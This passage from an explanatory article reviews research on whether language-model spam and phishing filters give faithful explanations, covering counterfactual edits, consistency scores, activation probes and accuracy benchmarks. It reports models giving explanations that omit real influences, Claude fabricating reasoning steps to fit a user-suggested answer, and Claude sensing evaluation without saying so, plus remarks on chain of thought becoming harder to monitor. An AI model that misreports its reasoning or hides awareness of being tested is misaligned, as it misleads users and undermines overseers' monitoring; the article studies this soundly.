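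If these changes were random, about as many applications would lose approval as gain it. The difference between the two groups was about 90 applications, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a million tries. The responses cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. This is strong evidence that Claude's explanations left out a real influence, but it doesn't show which applicants would have had a different decision without that influence.

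The study reports an influence as hidden only if the model cited it in 30% or less of the changed decisions, and it excluded many others because the models cited them openly. A mail operator could run the same test by adding and removing a detail, such as a foreign-sounding sender's name, in a few thousand emails.

### Asking the model to edit the email

In the tests so far, the researcher chooses what to change. The model can also choose the change itself, by editing an email so that its own label would change. The edited email is called a counterfactual self-explanation. This method suits classifiers particularly well because they have only a few labels and a program can check the model's claim without interpreting any prose.

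The procedure has three stages. Take the forged copy of the supplier's invoice, which differs from the genuine one only in its link:

1. The model labels the email, and the label is "spam".
2. The program asks the model to change the email as little as possible so that it would label it "ham".
3. The program gives the edited email to the same model in a fresh session, without the first label, and records the new label.

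These are three edits that the model might make, with invented results:

| Edit in stage 2 | Label in stage 3 | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the link with the supplier's real one | Spam | The edit failed, so the link alone didn't decide the label |
| Puts the subject in lower case and removes the exclamation marks | Ham | The style of the subject line decided the label, and the filter would let through a politely worded forgery |
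| Replaces the whole email with a note about lunch | Ham | Almost nothing, because nearly any filter would pass the new email |

A useful edit therefore has to change the label and also has to be small. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models could rarely do both. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, simple yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. These tasks have so few features that the researchers could get the model's answer for every possible combination, 1,920 of them in the income task. They therefore knew exactly how small an edit could be and still change the answer. If x is the original case, x′ the model's edited version, x* the nearest case with the other label and d the distance between two cases, then

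excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

which is zero for a perfect edit.

When the researchers asked for an edit that would change the answer, the edits worked 97% of the time on the income task but were usually far larger than necessary. Asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest values allowed (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, because most edits were too small to change the answer. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working edit only 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

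Random variation in the models' answers can't account for much of this. The researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, applied the three-stage procedure to ordinary text. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families judged whether film reviews were positive, and whether one sentence followed from another. The share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The models ranged from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, about six doublings, so the share differed greatly between the smallest and largest. The trend can't continue much further, because the share can't exceed 100%.

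Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Size may matter a lot among small models and very little among large ones. If so, an operator who cares about the explanations would have reason to avoid the smallest models, but little reason to expect much from the most expensive ones.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the main reasons for its label before it edited the text. The edits became smaller, and more of them fell on words that human readers had marked as evidence, but they changed the label less often. The explanations looked more human but were less faithful, so an operator who chose between prompts by reading the explanations would probably have picked the wrong one. Keeping the original labelling in the same conversation gave the highest rate of changed labels in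 12 of 20 comparisons.

(The film-review edits stayed close to the original text, which may seem to conflict with the oversized edits in the income and house-price tasks. But Kalyvas's team measured only how much of the text had changed. With free text, nobody can list every possible email and find the smallest edit that would have worked.)

### Predicting the next label

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases.

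The test used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven sets of data, covering subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer to the first case and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

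(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

or the share of the original errors that the explanation removed. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79% (invented figures), the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The scores fell short of 100% partly because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor would have scored only 78%.

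Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to a wrong prediction, and the rate was around 7% even for the leading models. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

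The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in every family, which they take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. The advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from something another model could also supply, perhaps just a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

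The predictors in this study were all language models, and people seem to benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after they saw its explanation of a related answer. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. It would score only about 5% on the scale above. On the same kind of task, explanations raised the accuracy of language-model judges by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one.

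The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the next question, but sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. An administrator who reads a spam filter's explanations might similarly become more confident about how it will treat next month's invoices without predicting its decisions any better.

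### What a failed test proves

Several researchers think that hint tests understate how faithful explanations are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They took reasoning that had failed a hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so at least some of the reasoning that failed the test had affected the answer.

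They also sampled many responses to each question. With a professor's hint, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B would mention it. With two less conspicuous hints, extra samples made little difference. The first result suggests that the model could sometimes report the hint's influence, but a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach 89% over 16 independent tries (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The rate for a single response matters more in spam filtering, because a customer whose invoice has disappeared gets only one explanation.

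Mayne and colleagues make a different objection, that hint tests will stop working as models learn to ignore the hints. This hasn't happened yet with open-weight models. In Young's tests, hints changed the answer between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the model.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. A label may change for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested, since identical runs and trivial edits can also produce different labels. Edited text can look unnatural, which may provoke a refusal or another odd response. A model may also ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word has been deleted.

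These are good reasons to distrust a single before-and-after comparison, but the remedy seems to be better controls. An operator can run each version of an email several times with the same prompt, and check how often edits of similar size that shouldn't matter change the label. Unnatural text is harder to avoid, although taking the second case from real records, as the prediction study above did, solves much of the problem. The last objection partly supports the tests. As Herrewijnen's team acknowledges, if removing the words an explanation credits doesn't change the label, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

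Suppose a model labels the genuine invoice spam in ten runs out of ten and always gives the payment deadline as the reason. With only the subject line changed to lower case, it labels the invoice ham in all ten runs. This proves only that, for this email, the capitals must have affected the label, given everything else in it, and that the explanation left them out.

It remains possible that the deadline mattered as well. One more edit, which restores the capitals and deletes the deadline, would help to settle this:

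| | Deadline kept | Deadline deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Capitals kept** | Spam | Not yet tested |
| **Capitals removed** | Ham | Not needed |

If the untested version, with the capitals but without the deadline, is classified as ham, the spam label needed both features, and the explanation was true but incomplete. If it is classified as spam, the deadline was neither necessary for the label nor enough to produce it without the capitals, so the explanation was wrong. In both cases, the supplier should stop writing subject lines in capitals.

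The result may not hold for the next invoice, where the capitals might make no difference. As Turpin and colleagues point out about their own method, passing such a test also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because another edit might expose an influence that the explanation left out. To learn how often a filter's explanations can be trusted, operators have to repeat the test on a large sample of real mail, and even then they will learn only about the features they chose to change.

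## Measurements of explanations from inside the model

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities, or the intermediate values it computes to produce them, can compare a label with its explanation without guessing which features to edit. By one such measure, as many as 86% of a model's explanations counted against its own labels, although that figure is probably too high.

### Whether an explanation supports its own label

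Suppose a model labels a message "spam" with a probability of 0.90. When the operator adds the model's explanation to the prompt and asks again, the probability falls to 0.80. The label is still "spam", but the explanation has made it less likely. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, turned this kind of change into a score and applied it to detecting fake hotel and product reviews, a task close to spam filtering.

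Some researchers argue that a faithful explanation can't support a label and its opposite equally well. In one of their examples, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's very positive language both as a reason to call the review genuine and as a reason to call it fake.

An explanation e supports a label a if the model is more likely to write e when the prompt gives the label as a than when it gives the opposite label. For a text x, the measure of support is

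log [P(e | x, a) / P(e | x, not a)]

By Bayes' theorem, P(e | x, a) equals P(a | x, e) × P(e | x) / P(a | x). The P(e | x) terms cancel in the ratio, which leaves

score = log [P(a | x, e) / P(not a | x, e)] − log [P(a | x) / P(not a | x)]

The second form is the log-odds of the label with the explanation in the prompt, minus the log-odds without it. In the spam example, the explanation lowers the odds from 9:1 to 4:1, so in natural logarithms the score is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the explanation counts against the label. Zhao and Daumé used this form because the probability of a single label is easier to estimate than that of a whole paragraph. The two forms match exactly only if the model's probabilities are coherent across prompts, and those of language models often aren't.

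The study tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B on 1,600 TripAdvisor reviews and 2,000 Amazon reviews, half of them fake. The ready-made models did little better than guessing, so Zhao and Daumé trained them on the task until they reached an F1 score of 94% on hotel reviews and 93% on product reviews. They then gave each model its own label and asked for the main reasons behind it. Explanations scored below zero 85.6% of the time for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama 2 and 61.7% for Yi.

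In one case, Mistral correctly cited a guest's mention of a rival hotel as evidence that the review was genuine, calling it "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review". The explanation scored −2.7, and Zhao and Daumé note that the model often associates such comparisons with fake reviews. The prompt's one solved example, which GPT-4 had written about a different hotel, contains the same phrase. So this part of the explanation seems to come from the example rather than from whatever produced the label. If an operator includes a model's explanation in a spam prompt, the explanations that come back will probably repeat parts of it.

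### Why the share of inconsistent explanations may be inflated

Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if it scores below 0 and consistent if it scores above 2. In natural logarithms, a score above 2 means that the explanation multiplies the odds of the label by at least 7.4. Scores between 0 and 2 fall in neither group.

Zero is a harsh cut-off because the review is still in the prompt when the explanation is added. An explanation that accurately repeats evidence the model has already used adds nothing new, so it should score about 0, and small random changes would push many such explanations below zero. A faithful explanation could even score well below zero. If capital letters were the real reason for a "spam" label, stating this in the prompt might well make the label seem less well supported.

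Labels that start nearly certain make the problem worse. Long training on a small collection tends to push a classifier's probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the explanation lowers a label's probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is −2.3, although few people would call that a contradiction. Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was −5.6. A label that started at 0.999 and moved by that much would end at 0.79, so it would still be the model's output. The study doesn't give the starting probabilities, so readers can't tell how many explanations would have changed the label.

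The prompt also changes between the two measurements, since the second adds an "Analysis" section to the prompt used in training. The unfamiliar prompt may make a model less certain, whatever the analysis contains. Since the model starts by favouring its own label, any loss of certainty lowers the score.

Zhao and Daumé compared three wordings of the second prompt and found moderate to strong agreement between the resulting rankings of the explanations. But all three wordings contain the explanation, and the rankings would not change if every score were 3 points too low.

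Another result suggests that something like this happened with Mistral. They sampled 80 explanations for each review, and the best one still scored −2.1 on average for hotels and −2.8 for products. A model that labels reviews so accurately should probably be able to produce one supporting reason in 80 tries. The effect can't be universal, because Yi's ordinary explanations averaged +1.3 on hotel reviews. A simple control would be to substitute an explanation of a different review and measure how far the score falls. Without that control, the 62% to 86% range shows that many explanations failed to strengthen the label, but not that most gave reasons against it.

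### Training models to write more consistent explanations

A constant error in the score matters less in a comparison of two sets of explanations from the same model. Zhao and Daumé used the score to train each model, showing it pairs of sampled explanations and rewarding it for preferring the higher-scoring one in each pair.

To find out whether the new explanations were also more faithful, they trained "student" models to imitate the original classifier. Each student learned from 10 or 20 reviews, along with the classifier's labels and, in some versions, its explanations. It then had to predict the classifier's labels for new reviews without seeing any explanation. The last three columns give the students' F1 scores:

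| Classifier and reviews | Average consistency, before → after training | Labels only | With original explanations | With trained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2, hotels | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi, hotels | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2, products | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
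| Yi, products | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The trained explanations helped the student models more than the original ones in all six cases, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. The largest gain is one of the least certain, because results for student models trained on only 10 of Yi's product reviews varied a lot between training runs.

The consistency score is a poor guide for comparing models. Mistral's original hotel explanations had an average score of −5.6, yet they improved the students by 10.7 points, more than any other original explanations. If these explanations had contradicted the labels, they should have made the students worse.

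Training on this score can also reward an explanation for stating the label, since any text that raises the label's probability improves the score. In both of the study's before-and-after examples, the trained explanation opens by stating that the review is truthful or deceptive, while the original goes straight to its reasons. Some of the improvement in consistency may come from that opening sentence. The student test is less vulnerable to this because the students make their predictions without explanations, so its smaller gains are better evidence that the training helped.

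### Which words matter for the label and for the explanation

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) tests whether a model's label and its explanation depend on the same words in an email. Like the input-changing tests, its method alters the email, but it covers every word and measures changes in probability rather than whether the label changes.

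The program hides a random selection of words from the model, then reveals one more word and records how much the probability of the label changes. The average change over many random selections is that word's contribution to the label. The program calculates each word's contribution to the explanation in a similar way. Suppose it finds these contributions for three words in the plumbing supplier's invoice (invented numbers):

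| Word | Contribution to the label | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| URGENT | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Friday | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| link | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two columns, which is 1 if they are in the same proportions and 0 if no row is nonzero in both. Here it is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06) / 0.46, or about 0.46. The capitals mattered most for the label, and the link for the explanation.

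Kuikel's team applied this to 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones:

| Model | Alignment on phishing emails | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The models with the best-aligned explanations caught the fewest phishing emails. When all three models labelled the same phishing email, Llama 2 got it wrong with an alignment score of 0.99, while Wizard got it right with a score of 0.29. An operator who chose a model by its alignment score would have picked one that missed more than half of the phishing emails.

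This is very thin evidence for a general trade-off between alignment and accuracy. With only 20 phishing emails, a measured catch rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. There are only three models, all small and old, and they differ in other ways. The two Llamas are base versions, which nobody had trained to follow instructions, while Wizard had this training. The Llamas labelled 32 and 34 of the 40 emails legitimate, which suggests a strong default answer more than careful use of the text. (Both did far better after training on phishing.)

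Scores so close to 1 could also be a product of the method. If hiding any word disturbs the label and the explanation in much the same way, the two columns will match whatever the explanation says. The score doesn't take the explanation's meaning into account, so a model could write "this message is safe because it mentions a bank" and get a high score as long as "bank" mattered for both outputs.

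### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Neither of these scores shows how a model gets from an email to a label. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for every token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying groups of activations that represent recognisable concepts and following how they affect one another.

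Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic found that it uses two parallel paths, one that approximates the total and another that determines the last digit exactly, which together give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of calculating. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of why people misreport their reasons.

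Other models also seem to add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the spirals for each, which is again very different from the standard method of carrying the 1.

Models do carry out some of the steps they write down, though. Claude's written working for the square root of 0.64 includes the square root of 64, and Anthropic found activations that represented this step. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8.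 When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to match.

Researchers can test these accounts by altering the activations. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Anthropic replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so it must have used the state to find the answer.

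The method is far from practical for a mail filter. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the missing cosine calculation could have happened in the part it didn't capture. At the time, a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an invoice with its headers is usually longer.

### Answers that researchers can read before the reasoning starts

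It takes much less work to check only whether the answer is already present in the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something about a model's output from its activations. They tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement about history contains an anachronism.

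For each of 500 questions, they recorded the activations at the last token before the model began its chain of thought. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. The result is an AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the figures for Gemma 2 9B:

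| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was almost perfect where reasoning did not affect accuracy, and weakest where reasoning helped most. On logic problems, the model seems to work out much of the answer as it writes.

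The probe predicts a model's answers even when they are wrong. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model got just 67% of the anachronism questions right, and the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer could do well on models that are usually right, but it could not have predicted so many mistakes.

A model can have an answer early and still change it when given bad reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, including correct ones.

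Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along w while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally hard pushes in a random direction. To support a false answer, the model sometimes invented a fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The experiment can't show how often models do this without a push, but it shows that they can write an argument for an answer they didn't reach through that argument.

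The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. When Cox's team altered the activations of one, the answer rarely changed in either direction. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to use an external tool, and could sometimes detect the decision from a model's activations before it wrote its first word of reasoning. Altering the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

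*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.68, about as well as a prediction from the text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.976. Some of that increase may be trivial, because the reasoning may already contain the decision by then.

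Probes can also mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe placed just before a model mentions a possible answer may be detecting the upcoming mention rather than a decision. Cox's probe is less prone to this error because it reads the activations before any reasoning. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and similar tools can produce plausible findings even in networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of emotion in a dead fish. Comparing each result with a random alternative, as Cox's team did when it altered the activations, is a partial safeguard.

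Spotting spam is probably more like spotting an anachronism than solving a logic puzzle, so a filter's label may often be settled before the reasoning begins. An operator of an open-weight model could check this by training the same kind of probe on 500 emails. If the probe predicted nearly all the labels, the reasoning would rarely determine them. The reasoning might still name the right features, but the operator could no longer assume that it did just because it came before the label.

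### Models that put activations into words

Another approach is to train models to describe what their activations contain. Researchers at Anthropic did this in December 2025 with "activation oracles", models that answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. An operator who had fine-tuned a spam filter on old mail could ask it whether it had learned to treat capitals as a sign of spam, without first working out which edit to a message would reveal this.

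In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to write such descriptions without knowing which descriptions were correct. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

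This training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The second copy could in principle learn to decode a false statement, as long as the first copy always used it for the same activations. The researchers still found that the descriptions in three Claude models became more informative during training, and they checked several findings by other methods. In one case, the descriptions helped them trace Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data.

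They also used the method to look for cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the descriptions showed such awareness more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned it in writing. But the descriptions also showed awareness in 4% of the ordinary conversations used as controls. With that rate of false alarms, the method can compare large groups of messages but is a weak basis for judging a single one. At that rate, it would report an unstated reason in about 400 of 10,000 emails that had none.

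Tools that read concepts directly from a model's middle layers have similar trouble with noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on a version of one such tool that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Much of the improvement comes from discarding groups of activations that give poor readings, and the tool still has to filter out spurious words afterwards.

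Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model by inspecting its activations. His team at Anthropic has shifted its focus from seeking complete explanations of models towards safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Labelling an email takes far less work than solving the problems in such tests, so a strong model may have little need to write anything down before it chooses "spam". Most mail operators couldn't inspect the model's activations instead, because the company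 they rent it from returns only text and perhaps some probabilities.

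## Accuracy tests on spam and phishing mail

A filter can label mail accurately even if its explanations are unreliable. Tests suggest that a good language model can recognise most phishing without any training on email, but many models flag far too much legitimate mail. An operator with its own labelled mail can probably do at least as well with a much cheaper conventional filter.

### Rspamd's tests of GPT

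When Rspamd announced its GPT plugin in July 2024, it published results for two GPT models and for its usual Bayes filter:

| | Trained Bayes filter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate messages flagged** | 22 of 1,739 (1.3%) | 35 of 298 (11.7%) | 25 of 282 (8.9%) |
| **Spam caught** | 735 of 784 (94%) | 129 of 198 (65%) | 178 of 187 (95%) |
| **Messages left unlabelled** | 2.1% | 4.8% | 10.0% |

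The gap between 1.3% and 8.9% could come from the classifiers, the mail or both, because they were tested on different mail. The Bayes filter was trained on 1,102 sorted messages and then labelled others from the same well-kept collection. The GPT models had no such training and labelled a smaller collection that the Rspamd project calls low in quality, with many legitimate messages that look like spam even to people.

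The two GPT models are easier to compare with each other. Of the spam messages each model labelled, GPT-4o missed 5% and GPT-3.5 missed 35%. But GPT-4o left twice as many messages unlabelled, which may make its other figures look better than they should, as may also have happened with Copilot in Bartell's repeated runs.

Rspamd also tried training a Bayes filter on mail labelled by GPT. The filter flagged 19 spam messages and 43 legitimate ones as spam, a precision of 0.31, and left about a third of the mail unlabelled. Its accuracy on the 340 messages it did label was 0.85, slightly higher than GPT's own 0.84, but only because 312 of them were legitimate. Labelling all 340 as legitimate would have given an accuracy of 0.92. GPT had missed a third of the spam in its own test, so the Bayes filter probably learned from many wrong labels.

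### Precision when spam is rare

Most of these tests use about as much spam as legitimate mail, which makes precision look high. If s is the share of mail that is spam, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f)

With 95% recall and an 8.9% false positive rate, GPT-4o would catch 475 spam messages and flag about 45 legitimate ones in a set of 1,000 messages that is half spam, a precision of 91%. If only 100 of the 1,000 were spam, it would catch 95 and flag about 80 legitimate ones. Its precision would be 54%, so nearly half of the spam folder would be legitimate mail. For precision to return to 91%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

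Established filters do better than that. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), an independent test of email security products, the free version of Rspamd caught 89.4% of spam and flagged 0.56% of legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin (2026) reports that a commercial filter from Bitdefender caught 99.98% and flagged no legitimate mail. These figures show what a language model would have to match to replace such a filter, but they don't measure how well the products interpret text, because the products can use much more than the text of a message.

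### Models with no training on email

One impressive detection rate for an untrained model comes with very little evidence about false positives. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in 2024 on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Each model rated how suspicious an email was, and a rating above 50% counted as a detection:

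| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Phishing written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| AI-written phishing sent to volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written phishing for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2% to 50%, depending on the model that wrote it |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails overall. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but a sample that small is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 15%.

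The 97.25% also depends on the mix of emails. The researchers' own tool had produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails, so the test largely measures how well Claude recognises one style of attack. All ten of its misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. This is surprising because those emails came from public databases, and Claude may have seen some of them in training. The 81% is probably the more useful figure for someone who runs a mail server.

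A lower threshold would not have made GPT-4o accurate, because its average rating was almost the same for legitimate emails (22) as for the phishing emails that Claude had written (24).

In a smaller test with 20 emails and five models, Heiding and colleagues also varied the question, asking each model either to describe an email's intention or to say how suspicious it was. The models detected much more phishing when asked about suspicion. With that question, Claude caught all the phishing emails and flagged none of the five legitimate ones, but Mistral wrongly flagged many of the legitimate emails. The paper's summary says that asking about suspicion did not increase false positives, which doesn't fit Mistral's result, but five legitimate emails are too few to tell whether it did.

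Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, ran a much larger test on text messages, with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate. They gave each model either instructions alone or instructions plus ten examples of spam:

| Model | Legitimate flagged, no examples | Spam missed, no examples | Legitimate flagged, ten examples | Spam missed, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
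| DeepSeek | 0.8% | 15.4% | 0.5% | 32.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16.8% | 8.1% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.6% | 1.6% | 31.8% | 8.7% |

No model kept both missed spam and wrongly flagged legitimate messages below 5%. GPT-4 almost never flagged a legitimate message but missed one spam message in seven, while Llama 2 flagged more than half of the legitimate messages. Including the same ten examples in the prompt made GPT-4 miss more spam and Mixtral flag more legitimate messages, so a prompt tuned for one model may increase another model's errors.

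Better examples improved GPT-4's accuracy. It reached 97.2% with medium-length examples chosen to cover the kinds of message it had got wrong, and 97.6% when it also reasoned step by step. These figures may be a little high, because Salman and Basta kept trying new examples until accuracy stopped improving.

### Phishing is easier to recognise than spam

Some of the errors come from the word "spam" itself. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) introduces a benchmark with three labels instead of two. It contains 3,300 real emails and six rewritten versions of each, for 23,100 in total. The current version of the study tests Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B.

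Gemini reached an F1 score of 0.958 on phishing when it was given the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text. On spam, neither model scored above 0.428. From the text alone, Gemini recognised only 29% of the spam and labelled 4,930 spam emails as valid. Adding the other details reduced the number of valid emails it labelled as phishing from 398 to 215, but also reduced the share of spam it recognised to 25%.

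The benefit for phishing is probably overstated. Many of the original emails lacked these details, so a language model invented them. Its rules allowed only fake or look-alike domains in rewritten phishing emails but allowed real company domains in everything else. A classifier could therefore recognize phishing from the domain without reading the message.

The models may have scored poorly on spam because people disagree about what counts as spam. One person may welcome an advertisement from a real shop that another considers spam, and Toth and colleagues accept that the line between spam and valid mail is thin. Phishing is more clearly defined, because it depends on whether the sender is lying about who they are and what they want.

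The rewritten versions also test consistency. Gemini labelled all seven versions correctly for 63% of the original emails and got all seven wrong for 15%.

### Filters trained on other people's mail

Training improves nearly every classifier, but the published accuracies are often too good to be true of new mail. Kuikel and colleagues, whose alignment scores appeared in the discussion of explanations, also trained four models to separate phishing from ham:

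| Model | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| BERT | 98.55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.90% |
| Wizard 7B | 83.68% |

BERT is a language model from 2018 that classifies text rather than writing it, and it is many times smaller than the other three. Model size did not determine the ranking here. Wizard caught the most phishing before training but finished last after it.

These results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on other mail. All 2,500 legitimate emails came from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and all 2,500 phishing emails came from a separate collection that the researchers limited to 2015 and later. A classifier could do very well by learning what Enron's mail looks like. The test doesn't show how it would classify legitimate mail that looks different, such as a plumbing supplier's invoice from 2026.

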